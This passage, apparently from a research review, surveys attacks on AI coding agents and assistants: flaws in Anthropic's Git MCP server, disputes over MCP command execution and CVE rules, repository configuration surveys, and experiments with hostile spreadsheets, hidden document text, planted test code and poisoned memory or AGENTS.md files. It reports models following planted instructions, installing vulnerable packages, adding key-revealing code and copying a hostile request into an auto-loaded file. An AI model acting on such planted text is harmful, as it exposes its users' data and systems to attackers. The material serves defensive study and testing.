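Anthropic maintains an MCP server for Git as a reference implementation that other developers can copy. In January 2026 the security company Cyata described three flaws in it. An attacker could exploit them by planting text in a project description or web page that an agent would read, leading the model to call the server's tools with inputs the attacker chose. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* gives the discoverers' account. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute,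 provides the official descriptions in *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).

| Record | What went wrong | What a misled model could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server ignored the limit when a user's settings confined it to one repository | Work in other repositories on the computer | The server checks each location against the limit |
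| CVE-2025-68143 | The tool for creating repositories accepted any location | Turn any accessible folder into a repository | The developers removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | The server passed inputs to Git without checking them | Overwrite files by supplying a Git option where the server expected the name of a version | The server rejects such inputs |

MCP did not require any of this behaviour. The ignored limit and the unchecked input were ordinary bugs, and the developers fixed them without taking anything away from legitimate users. The tool for creating repositories performed its stated function, but Anthropic removed it because the server is meant only for existing repositories, much as LibreOffice removed part of its forms feature.

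An attacker who combined the first two flaws could make the server read private files outside any project, such as a user's login keys, and add them to the model's input. Cyata notes that the attacker would still have needed a way to get the files out.

Running a program required a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or a code editor's built-in file tool. A misled model could then create a repository and write settings that made Git run a program through its filters, the feature behind one of the Codex Desktop records. Cyata's claim that the flaws worked in any configuration is true of reading and destroying files, but not of running code. The severity rating is medium in all three records.

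A review of either server alone could have missed the attack, because writing a text file is a normal function of a filesystem server and Git is supposed to apply its settings. The attack worked only if a user had installed both servers, which many people had done because a coding agent needs both.

Cyata sent its first report in June 2025, covering the ignored limit and the creation of repositories. The next day it was marked "informative", a label for reports that do not require a fix. Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata showed that the flaws could destroy files and run code, and accepted it in September. The three CVEs followed on 17 December. The first assessment is hard to defend, because the ignored limit was a failure to apply a user's security setting.

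### Whether starting a program is a flaw

OX Security, another security company, argued more broadly that the MCP settings entry itself is unsafe, because Anthropic's software for building MCP products starts whatever program the entry names. CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that OX's researchers say they used this to run commands on six companies' live services and to take over thousands of public servers. The article also reports that Anthropic and other MCP developers replied that the behaviour is by design.

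OX Security says in *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system running a vulnerable Anthropic MCP* that it repeatedly asked for a change to the protocol and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". OX estimates that the design affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. These figures measure how widely developers use the software, but an installation is exposed only if someone without the owner's authority can write the entry.

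Anthropic has a point about the convention, because a harness can't use a local server without starting it, and a user who writes the entry has chosen the program. But if a website lets customers configure their own agents and accepts entries from strangers, a stranger's program runs on the website's server with the operator's permissions, just as the printing service used its own authority to read the payroll file. The website's developers are at fault for accepting those entries, as vendors were for letting their tools run Git on untrusted folders.

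OX's strongest argument is that the developers of shared software can prevent the mistake with the least effort. If hundreds of projects build on the same software, each team otherwise has to discover the danger and write its own check, and some will get it wrong. A safeguard in the shared software would reach all of them through an update. Keras's three repairs support this view, and h5py's developers asked for a central control in HDF5 for the same reason.

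flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that strongly criticises Anthropic, lists the four changes that OX proposed:

- replacing free-form commands with a manifest, a fixed declaration of what the server runs
- allowing only commands on an approved list, which would block high-risk programs by default
- requiring developers to opt in explicitly before an entry can use options that change while the product is running
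- having marketplaces for MCP servers verify developers' identities and require signed declarations

A list of approved commands removes the need to identify every dangerous program. It would still face the other objection raised on Git's mailing list in 2017, because it would block legitimate programs that people rely on until someone added them. The explicit opt-in would disrupt fewer people. A user with a fixed entry for a familiar server would notice no difference, while a developer whose product builds entries from customers' input would have to turn the feature on.

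## What vulnerability records and repository surveys count

OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether software is flawed if it runs any program named in its settings. The same question arises whenever someone requests a CVE for a documented feature, and the answer determines whether the case enters the public catalogue. A count of CVEs therefore depends on many judgements about what to call a vulnerability. Surveys of public repositories avoid those judgements by counting risky settings directly, but a risky setting may never harm anyone. In the records and surveys about agents, the agent is the potential victim.

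### Who decides

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are the organisations that may assign CVEs. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) puts their number at nearly 500, and many are software companies that assign CVEs for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor, decides first whether to assign a CVE.

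A researcher can challenge a vendor's refusal to assign an identifier. If the problem is already public, a supervising organisation known as a Root must decide for itself whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the problem is still private and the vendor says no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to open a formal dispute.

Disputes over whether an issue is a vulnerability can be decided for or against the vendor. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, describe a vendor that did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. Another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) disputed this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Some attendees said such decisions can be ambiguous, especially where the guidance doesn't clearly cover the case.

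Departing from a specification is not enough for a bug to receive a CVE. The curl project's post *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes a bug that could make curl, a widely used program for transferring data, accept a website certificate it should have rejected, but only under a series of very unlikely conditions. The developers fixed the bug but refused to assign a CVE, arguing that every CVE for such common software creates work for security teams around the world. MITRE, which runs the CVE Program's secretariat, upheld the refusal in June 2026, more than four months after the dispute began.

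### What the rules say about documented behaviour

Behavior doesn't have to depart from the specification to count as a vulnerability either. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effects, such as harm to the confidentiality of data or the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The contractor's report would meet that definition, because the company expects outsiders not to read its payroll, even if no written rule says so.

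No CVE rule specifically covers documented behaviour. The closest guidance, which the CVE Program expanded in August 2026, concerns default settings. Under it, CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. They may decide otherwise if the default is both consistently well documented and widely known. According to the rules, these decisions probably require judgement and may be disputed more than others.

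The HDF5 library follows external storage references by default. A CNA could refuse to assign a CVE for this behavior because the specification has described external references since 1998. Or it could assign one on the grounds that the danger was not widely known, since Heber and Pourmal found that people treat HDF5 files as inert data.

Under the rules, CNAs also should not count a well-documented change from the default as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it. This exclusion doesn't apply to the GitSpawn attacks, because a stranger put the dangerous Git setting in the folder. The IDEsaster attacks are harder to classify because the agent changes an editor setting with its user's permissions while following a stranger's text, and the rules don't specify whether that counts as a change by an authorised user.

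Another rule helps decide which product is at fault when one is vulnerable because it uses another's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, the CNA must assign a separate CVE to each known vulnerable implementation. If there isn't, a single CVE covers them all. This rule supports a record against Keras, because Keras can load a model's weights safely by refusing external references. It equally supports a separate record for each coding agent that runs Git without turning off core.fsmonitor.

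A documented feature can later be classed as a vulnerability, because the rules let CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes change. The rules give the use of unencrypted protocols as an example. If a CNA can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss it. The written rules therefore favour recording doubtful cases, although the vendor often makes the first decision.

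### Who should repair what

The parties to these disputes mostly agree about how the attacks work but disagree about where the fault lies, which determines who has to fix the problem.

| Position | Where the fault lies | What defenders should repair |
|---|---|---|
| The HDF Group, on HDF5 | The service that opened a stranger's file | The service's handling of external references and its access to secrets |
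| Git's security team, in Steven's account | The program that ran Git on an untrusted folder | The way each editor or agent calls Git |
| Vendors that issue warnings | The user's decision to trust the input | The user's choice of projects, web pages and tools |
| Marzouk, on code editors | The combination of agent and editor | At least one of the steps that the attack needs |

The HDF Group is right that anyone who blamed HDF5 and waited for a corrected library would have left the service exposed. But this argument applies only to updates that fix errors, and a different change to HDF5 could help: the group is developing a policy mechanism and a profile for untrusted files. It also concedes that "working as designed" does not remove its responsibility. Operators should still repair their services immediately rather than wait for the new mechanism.

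According to the CVE record for one Codex flaw, reproduced by Debian's security tracker, Codex collected information about a repository "without disabling the repository-local core.fsmonitor setting". This wording treats the setting as normal Git behaviour and makes Codex, the calling program, responsible for turning it off. OpenAI could do that without waiting for Git's developers or disrupting projects that use the setting. But every other vendor has to make the same fix, and Manifold found seven agents whose developers had missed at least one place where it was needed.

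It matters who wrote an MCP setting. Anthropic regards starting the program named in an MCP entry as expected behaviour, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that Codex's command-line version received a CVE for running commands from such entries at startup without asking the user. An attacker who could tamper with the repository's configuration files could choose those commands.

Vendors that leave a feature in place often make users responsible for what they open. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* responds to a report about a malicious program placed in a repository under Git's name. Under what Cursor calls "shared responsibility", customers decide which repositories, web content and tools to introduce, so attacks that depend on malicious input generally fall outside its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. This policy is reasonable for a project that the customer's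 own staff wrote, but much less so for an unfamiliar web page, because people ask an agent to read such pages so that they don't have to.

Warnings have the same weakness. Marzouk advises users of AI code editors to check the sources they add for hidden instructions, including invisible characters. A careful user might check one important document this way, but probably not every page an agent opens in a day.

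A vendor can also refuse to fix a problem because it considers it too minor or does not class it as a vulnerability, but neither reason means that the data is safe. Google told Checkmarx that the link problem in Gemini was "not severe enough for us to track it as a security bug", because tracking a bug creates monitoring and escalation work for its product teams. Microsoft said that the image leak in Copilot Chat did not meet its classification for a vulnerability, but asked engineers to explore ways of making the behaviour clearer to users.

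Marzouk's diagnosis explains the editor attacks best. These attacks need hostile text that the model follows, a tool call that the user doesn't have to approve, and an editor feature that acts on the result. Removing any one of these stops the attack, but no single vendor is responsible for the combination. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, so somebody still has to choose which developer should act.

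### One feature, many records or none

The Hacker News lists example attacks from IDEsaster with the outcome for each product. Three editor features produced ten CVEs.

| Documented editor feature | Products with a CVE | Products listed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Remote JSON schemas | Cursor, Roo Code, JetBrains Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev, Claude Code |
| Settings that name an executable | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code |
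| Multi-root workspaces | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None |

A search of the catalogue for leaks through remote schemas would find half of the affected products listed in the table's first row. Claude Code has no CVE because Anthropic responded with a security warning instead. If a product has no CVE, that therefore doesn't mean the attack failed against it.

In other cases, the count is too high. The rules recommend a separate identifier for every flaw that developers can fix independently, and allow a new one for any flaw that remains after an incomplete fix. Codex received three CVEs for different Git settings, and Keras received three for different ways of making an HDF5 file refer to another file. Separate records help users find out which version to install, but they make one underlying mistake look like several.

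Vendors fix some flaws without publishing a record of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Manifold reported a flaw in Cursor that let a project run commands before the user had trusted the project. Cursor shipped a fix three days later, but it closed the report as "informative" and published no advisory. The flaw became public only because Manifold wrote an article about it.

Private software is mostly missing from the catalogue too, because the rules advise against assigning CVEs to products that were never publicly available. The company's printing service could leak payroll files for years without receiving a CVE. Public cloud services can receive them, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did for EchoLeak.

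Formal disputes do little to help estimate what is missing from vulnerability records. The people who run the CVE catalogue are familiar with disagreements over intended behaviour. MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, notes that one person's vulnerability may be another's "intended functionality". A CVE Program dispute policy (2022) gives the example of a developer who believes the technology is "behaving as intended". VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a second version of that policy, in effect since July 2025.

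Few published records show signs of such disagreement. runZero counted about 40,000 CVE records for 2025 and found that 120 were marked as disputed in January 2026. CNAs had withdrawn another 85 after publication. These totals cover disputes of every kind but exclude cases that never received a record because the vendor considered the behaviour intended.

Searching by type of flaw doesn't measure the harm from documented features. GCVE's *CWE-1188* lists 502 entries for software with an insecure default that someone was supposed to change. The list mixes CVEs with GitHub advisories, so one flaw can appear more than once. It also includes products that simply ship with authentication turned off, and it misses the Keras external-link flaw, which is filed under path traversal.

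### What public repositories contain

A survey can include risky settings that nobody has reported. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined the configuration files that people publish for coding agents. The paper uses "harness" to mean these files, not the software around the model.

The researchers started with 9,295 candidate GitHub repositories, found through topic labels, mentions of configuration files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They removed duplicates, repositories with too little agent configuration, and those whose scans failed. Of the 3,171 that remained, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of configuration, and 511 were collections of skills.

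A scanner applied fixed rules to the files, three of which concerned security. One rule checked for MCP entries that name a software package without specifying an exact version, so the same entry can run different code after the publisher releases an update. The other two checked for broad permissions that let an agent run commands without asking, either in the project's settings or in a skill.

| Finding | Setups affected | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant kind of file |
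|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad permission in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | Not reported |

Of the 511 skill collections, 19 contained a broad permission. Three further rules checked for missing or badly formatted fields, and including their results raised the total for setups to 17.9 per cent. Those problems can stop a skill or agent from loading properly, but they are not security exposures.

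To check the scanner, the team wrote a second program that downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same rules. It reproduced every finding in the three security categories kept in the final analysis. A language model then judged cases where the evidence was disputed or depended on context, such as a template that nobody was meant to run. One author also reviewed 743 cases by hand and agreed with the recorded labels in 93.3 per cent of them. In the 157 cases that had needed the model's judgement, agreement was 70.7 per cent, or 0.23 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

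The two programs agreed perfectly, but this confirmed only that they followed the same mistaken rule. Both treated permission to use a common file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can start other programs. Claude Code's documentation says that a broad permission for the command doesn't cover that use. The researchers removed 62 findings after reading it.

Kapner and colleagues did not check a sample of unflagged repositories, so the number of risky settings the scanner missed is unknown. Their rules left out some build tools and Git permissions, and they excluded 1,633 repositories that contained only instruction files. A survey like this would also miss most hostile Git settings of the GitSpawn type, because cloning a repository doesn't copy the sender's .git configuration.

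The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tooling, and the results give a little-used repository the same weight as a popular one, so the 15.4 per cent figure is not an estimate for agents in general. It also does not measure how many projects are vulnerable, because a developer may have deliberately granted a broad permission inside a sandbox with no private data. The study did not run the agents to see what the settings allowed in practice.

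The survey also included an experimental rule for detecting a more complicated danger, in which a component could pass a password or access key to something that used the network. The rule flagged six repositories, all of them false alarms. Five were using a key to contact the service that had issued it, and the sixth contained code for counting tokens that the rule misclassified as access to a credential.

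dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, studied the instruction files themselves. They took 100 of the most popular GitHub projects with such a file and looked for six "smells", or signs of poor quality, using length limits, change histories and a language model. They detected at least one in 91 files. The first author then checked the model's detections, of which 93 per cent were correct for the most reliable category, rules that other tools already enforce. For conflicting instructions, only 57 per cent were correct.

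None of the six smells is a security flaw, so the 91 files do not represent 91 vulnerable projects. The study is still useful for reviewing an instruction file from outside. Forty-two files had more than 200 lines, and the longest had 1,477. Hostile additions are easier to overlook in long files. Another 24 files had not changed since they were created, although work on their projects had continued. An old file can refer to a package or web domain that its owner has since abandoned. In the llms.txt study, this problem led agents to install unknown packages.

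### Evidence of real attacks

The Hugging Face intrusion was a real attack in which an agent used a documented feature against someone else's system. The public evidence of attacks on agents is weaker. Manifold, Marzouk, Aim Security and Varonis demonstrated that their attacks worked, but their disclosures don't show how often criminals use them. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked through EchoLeak, and the searches by OffSeq and HOL covered only particular flaws in Codex Desktop and Hermes Agent.

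These attacks are also hard to notice because the software appears to be working normally. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion into its systems in such detail partly because it recovered the attacker's logs from an outside machine. Without those logs, the file read would have looked much like the service opening a valid dataset and displaying its rows as usual.

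## Controlled experiments with agents reading hostile files

A disclosure shows that an attack can work, but rarely how often it works or whether it would fail against another model. Experiments can answer both questions because researchers repeat an attack many times and change one condition at a time. In the experiments below, an agent or assistant reads a file that an attacker has prepared. Most report a success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal.

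### A budget with two totals

A person who opens a spreadsheet sees what Excel displays, but a model usually receives plain text that a program called an extractor has pulled from the file. Extraction is the usual choice because it costs about a hundredth as much as having the model process images of the pages. The extracted text can differ from what Excel displays even when the file is valid, because the OOXML standard separates a document's content from the rules for displaying it.

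*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget that stores its total as 1,000,000. The cell's number format, commonly used to present figures in thousands, tells Excel to divide the value by one thousand for display, so Excel shows $1,000. Suppose a contractor sends this budget to a manager, who approves the $1,000 total and passes the file to an agent. If the extractor ignores the number format, the agent receives 1,000,000, a thousand times the total the manager approved. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested returned the stored value, and only Apache Tika applied the format.

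This attack takes the software route, but it changes the information the model receives rather than misusing anyone's access to private files. The harm comes when someone with authority acts on the model's answer. The file contains no instruction that a cautious model could refuse and, in this case, no hidden text. The number format isn't suspicious in itself either, since 7 per cent of the 917 real spreadsheets in Li's sample had one that materially changed a displayed value.

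Li built five attacks from differences of this kind and tried each one ten times on the October 2026 versions of eight systems. Four were chat assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Copilot CLI, Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity). An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's version without pointing out a discrepancy.

| Attack | What a person sees | What the model may receive | Successes in 80 trials | Systems misled in at least nine of ten trials |
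|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 70 | 7 |
| Hidden text | A report with no security certificate | The same report with a false claim of one | 52 | 5 |
| Hidden part of a word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 49 | 5 |
| Omission | A pressure limit in the page footer | A manual with no limit | 46 | 4 |
| Order of text boxes | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 40 | 3 |

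The attacks succeeded in 64 per cent of the 400 trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Among the coding agents, attacks succeeded in 43 of 50 trials against Copilot CLI and 41 of 50 against Codex, but in only 12 against Claude Code and 11 against Antigravity. The agents' tool calls show that this difference arose because Copilot CLI and Codex read the text that a standard extractor returned, whereas Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In one trial Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Claude Code did not check for this mismatch and gave the wrong total in all ten trials.

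Li concludes that the outcome depended on how thoroughly an agent inspected the file, not on which model it used, and notes that Antigravity, using a smaller model, did as well as Claude Code. But the four agents differed in both model and harness, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects. Li's test of Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, helps separate them. The attacks succeeded in all 50 trials with Kimi K3 and in none with Grok 4.6. Both started from extracted text, but Grok also used a vision model to look at the displayed page. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal when the model determines how closely the agent inspects a file.

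In a separate experiment, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only extracted text, so they could not choose how to read the file. Each model answered a neutral question, such as how much was due on an invoice, using text from either an attack file or a clean version of the same document. Li left out the text-box attack because its result depends on the extractor. For the other four attacks, all three models still gave the attacker's answer in every trial with the attack text, and they gave the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had ignored their number format too, so the sum agreed.

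This is strong evidence that the extracted text caused the errors, because nothing else changed. A further 28 documents also misled the three models in all 84 answers. The test of complete products was less controlled, because Li asked the chat assistants to summarise each file but gave the coding agents specific tasks, and scored the two groups by different methods. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80 per cent of trials and Claude Code in 24 per cent, but the different requests could explain part of that gap.

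### From the OOXML standard to a model's answer

Li began with extractors, whereas Liu and colleagues, in their August 2026 study, began with the standard and traced each suspicious feature from the specification to the models' answers.

The language model read the standard and Microsoft's extensions in 23 portions and proposed 639 constructions that Office and an extractor might present differently. The researchers obtained working test files for 542 of these, and Office showed the harmless content and hid the planted content in 412 of them. At least one extractor returned the planted content in 163 cases. Removing 104 duplicates and 38 cases outside the study's scope left 21 constructions: twelve in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint.

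A spreadsheet cell can store a formula together with its last calculated result. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but many extractors can't calculate formulas, so they return the stored result. In the study's example, Excel shows 57,299 while the extractor returns 92,874, which the attacker planted.

All 13 extraction tools in the study returned planted content from at least one construction. Fourteen constructions worked on at least two-thirds of the tools that handle the relevant format, and the other seven worked on no more than a third. Success depended mostly on where the planted content was. Nearly every tool reads the cells of a spreadsheet, but fewer read descriptions of images or alternative versions of a passage.

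A tool that reads less isn't necessarily safer. The python-docx library exposed only one of the eight Word constructions, the best result of any Word tool. In Li's tests, the same library left out six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers and footnotes. A company that chose it to keep out hidden text could therefore miss a safety limit printed at the bottom of a page.

To see whether planted content reached the final answer, Liu and colleagues made 210 documents from excerpts of financial reports, ten for each construction. They ran 8,400 trials through four programming interfaces that accept office files, and the models repeated the planted fact in 48 to 76 per cent of trials, depending on the interface. They ran another 1,470 trials on seven web chatbots. Of the 21 constructions, 20 worked on at least one of the eleven services. The planted fact never appeared in 840 control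 trials with clean versions of the documents, so the models weren't inventing it.

The study also tested whether a better model would help. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, three Claude models of increasing capability, repeated planted content from the same 16 constructions when they received documents through the same conversion software. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also matched each other when they received documents the same way. The web version of GLM 5.2 was vulnerable to five constructions that didn't work through its programming interface. A new release of the converter pandoc changed the result for one construction, so a routine update can expose a product to an attack even if its model stays the same.

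Liu and colleagues don't call this a conventional software vulnerability, because the files are valid and no single component is at fault, but they still notified several providers of the problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) identified 25 mechanisms in PDFs comparable to those in office files, and every processing system and model platform in its tests had at least one gap.

### Hostile code and the user's request

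Building or testing a stranger's project is also dangerous for a coding agent, because it means running code that the project's author wrote. Test tools run that code by design, with the permissions of whoever starts them. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted hostile code, rather than instructions to the model, in the build and test files of 20 real projects. They measured whether the user's task and wording affected the attack.

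To find out how people talk to coding agents, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots on social media and kept 635 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. They sorted these into 15 styles and picked three that differed clearly from a plain request: chatty and vague, very short, and full of typing errors. A language model then rewrote the experiment's tasks in those styles, so the agents received imitations of real prompts rather than the prompts themselves.

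The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. It combined four tasks, four wordings, three sets of standing instructions, 20 projects and two ways of planting the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if data from the agent's test environment reached a server the researchers controlled.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
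| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Attacks succeeded about 5.3 times as often when the user asked for tests as when the user asked for a bug fix, although the paper gives the ratio as 4.5. Agents fixing bugs often had no need to run the hostile code. Its location doesn't explain the gap, because it was in a test file in both cases. Greater caution doesn't explain it either, because agents fixing bugs almost never gave a warning.

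Agents that read the hostile file were about twice as likely to trigger the attack when running tests as when installing. This comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers planted the code in a test file for testing and a build file for installation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats a build file as something to check and a test file as something to run. Differences in the files' contents may also have contributed.

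The wording of the request mattered much less, with attacks succeeding between 20.5 and 26.5 per cent of the time. Very short requests had the lowest rate, for which the paper gives two incompatible explanations. One passage suggests that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and discovered the hostile files, while another says that it did less work and stopped before reaching them. The second explanation is supported by the paper's worked example, in which the agent made 37 tool calls after a short request and 52 after the plain one. If so, the user gains little, because the agent avoids the attack by leaving part of the job undone.

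Standing instructions to be careful also did little to stop the attack. Agents with ordinary skills and security rules warned the user in 14.8 per cent of runs, compared with 10.5 per cent for agents without either, but the attack's success rate fell only from 22.6 to 22.3 per cent. Many warnings came after the code had started to run.

The researchers also tried other harnesses. With the same GPT-5.4 model and no extra instructions, attacks succeeded in 22.6 per cent of runs in Codex and 7.7 per cent in OpenCode. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 6.6 per cent of runs, but the agent completed none of its 610 tasks, so it may have reached the hostile code less often. The paper gives Codex's completion rate as 36.8 per cent in one table and 64.3 per cent in another, apparently for the same runs, so the completion figures are uncertain.

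### Files that load automatically

Many harnesses load AGENTS.md and similar instruction files automatically, whereas other project files, such as tests, reach the model only if the agent opens them, and then as tool results. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code also tells the model to follow the instruction files exactly, and Codex labels them as instructions.

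*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of file in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. The files held preferences and notes that the agent was meant to use and update across sessions. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already altered them, for example through a configuration the user had copied from a public website. They tried three attacks, each in a different file, with ten trials per model.

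| Agent and model | Add code that reveals a private key (file loads automatically) | Install an outdated, vulnerable package (agent chooses to read the file) | Recommend a particular credit card (agent chooses to read the file) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

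The results show that a file can be dangerous even if it doesn't load automatically. Opus 4.7 installed the package specified in such a file in nine of ten trials, but never added the code from the automatically loaded file. This difference doesn't establish which kind of file is more dangerous, because the attacker's goal also changed. Code that reveals a private key is plainly malicious, whereas projects often require a specific version of a package. The researchers warn against comparing the rates across goals.

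Comparisons within one column are more informative, at least between models running in the same agent. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both ran in Claude Code with the same files and task, so the difference between 80 and 0 per cent reflects how the two models responded to the instruction. GPT-5.2 scored zero on the package attack because it never carried out the installation, even though it accepted the instruction as legitimate.

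In longer sequences of sessions, what an agent left in the project could affect later sessions. Opus 4.7 refused to add the key-revealing code but left the instruction in the file every time, so a weaker model could still follow it later. With Haiku 4.5, the attack's success rate rose from 60 per cent in the first session to 100 per cent in the second, apparently because the project now contained code written to follow the instruction. In one case GPT-5.2 moved the request for the vulnerable package into AGENTS.md, where later sessions would load it automatically.

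*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of location more cleanly by moving the same text from one file to another in three simulated settings: coding, tool use and everyday office work. For coding tasks, the researchers first ran the agent on clean projects and selected files that it opened in all three trial runs. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed the planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in documentation, such as a README or a to-do list, as when it was in a code or data file. The words were identical, so the difference came from how the agent treated their location. In most failed attacks, the agent ignored the instruction rather than explicitly rejecting it.

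Hostile text can also fail because the agent never opens the file. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured this separately. They planted an instruction to run a harmless script in 100 public projects and asked the agent to explain each codebase. Their formula is:

success rate = share of sessions that reach the text × share of those sessions that comply

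In the least modular projects, whose code is least clearly divided into separate parts, the agent opened the file in 92.1 per cent of sessions and complied in 47.6 per cent of those, so the attack succeeded in about 44 per cent of sessions. In the most modular projects, the agent opened the file almost as often but complied less, and the success rate was only 26.5 per cent. If a file loads automatically, its contents always reach the agent, so any protection has to come from the agent not complying.

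The same study showed that automatic loading can also help the user. When the researchers added a rule to AGENTS.md against running scripts from the project, the success rate of an attack planted in another file fell from 25.7 to 10.2 per cent. All these figures come from one model, gpt-oss-120b, in the OpenCode harness, so they may not hold for newer models or for products that ask before running a command.

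### What each experiment isolates

An experiment isolates a feature's effect by changing the feature and keeping the model the same. Isolating the model's judgement requires giving different models the same material in the same harness, or testing whether one model treats identical text differently depending on where it appears. Several of the studies include some comparisons that isolate one of these effects and others that mix them.

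| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, extracted text only | The text from the file | Model and question | The feature's effect on the answer |
| Liu and colleagues, extraction tools | The tool | The file | How tools handle the feature, with no model involved |
| Liu and colleagues, three Claude models | The model | File and conversion software | The model's effect, which was nil |
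| Guo and colleagues | The location of the instruction | Its wording | The agent's judgement of different sources |
| Gadgil and colleagues, within one agent and attack | The model | Harness, file and task | Mostly the model's judgement |
| Gadgil and colleagues, between files | The file and the attacker's goal | The model | A mixture of feature and judgement |
| Zhu and colleagues, between tasks | The user's task and sometimes the hostile file | Model and harness | A mixture of judgement and how much code the task runs |
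| Li, eight products | Model, harness and sometimes the request | The attack files | A mixture of all of them |

The mixed comparisons are still useful. Someone who uses Codex to summarise invoices needs to know how the whole product behaves, and Li's test of complete products is closer to that situation than a test of a model answering questions about prepared text. But a developer can't tell from a mixed result whether to change the extractor, the harness or the model.

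The higher percentage for office files (64 per cent, against 45.5 per cent for hostile test code) does not establish that they are more dangerous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions of this kind rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. Their main example is jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), but the objection applies equally well here.

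Success means something different in each study. In Li's it is a wrong answer without a warning, in Zhu's it is data arriving at an attacker's server, and in one of Gadgil's attacks it is a recommendation for a credit card. An attack that steals data can easily do more harm than one that biases recommendations, even if it succeeds less often.

An average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Liu and colleagues gave each of their 21 constructions equal weight, so leaving out the seven that few tools read would probably have raised the overall rates without any change in the products. Claude's web assistant repeated planted content from 16 of the 21 constructions, or 76 per cent, and failed 80 per cent of Li's trials. These similar figures come from different sets of attacks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

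Results from small samples are noisy. *Bad Memory* ran the key-revealing attack on Haiku 4.5 in two experiments whose first sessions had the same set-up, and it succeeded in eight of ten trials in one and six of ten in the other. By a standard calculation, eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. Ten trials are enough to distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but not to rank two products with rates of 60 and 80 per cent. More trials don't help much if they all use the same document, because another document might give a different result.

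Results can differ even between two tests in one paper. In Day and colleagues' experiment with the protective AGENTS.md, attacks succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time without the rule. When they tested how an instruction's position in a README affected compliance, the same model complied in only 8 per cent of the sessions in which it read a plain instruction near the top. Both tests used the same ten projects, so differences in how the researchers planted the text probably had a large effect.

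A fair comparison of Codex and Claude Code would give both agents the same files, task and permissions, use many different documents, and record whether each agent finished the job. Zhu and colleagues use a helpful measure, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails, so a run doesn't count as a success if the agent avoided the attack by failing to do the work. Installing a project scored highest on this measure at 50 per cent, and fixing a bug came second at 44.7 per cent, although the bug fix had by far the lowest attack rate. The exact figures depend on the paper's completion data, which are inconsistent.

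## Whether agents can learn to see danger in a specification

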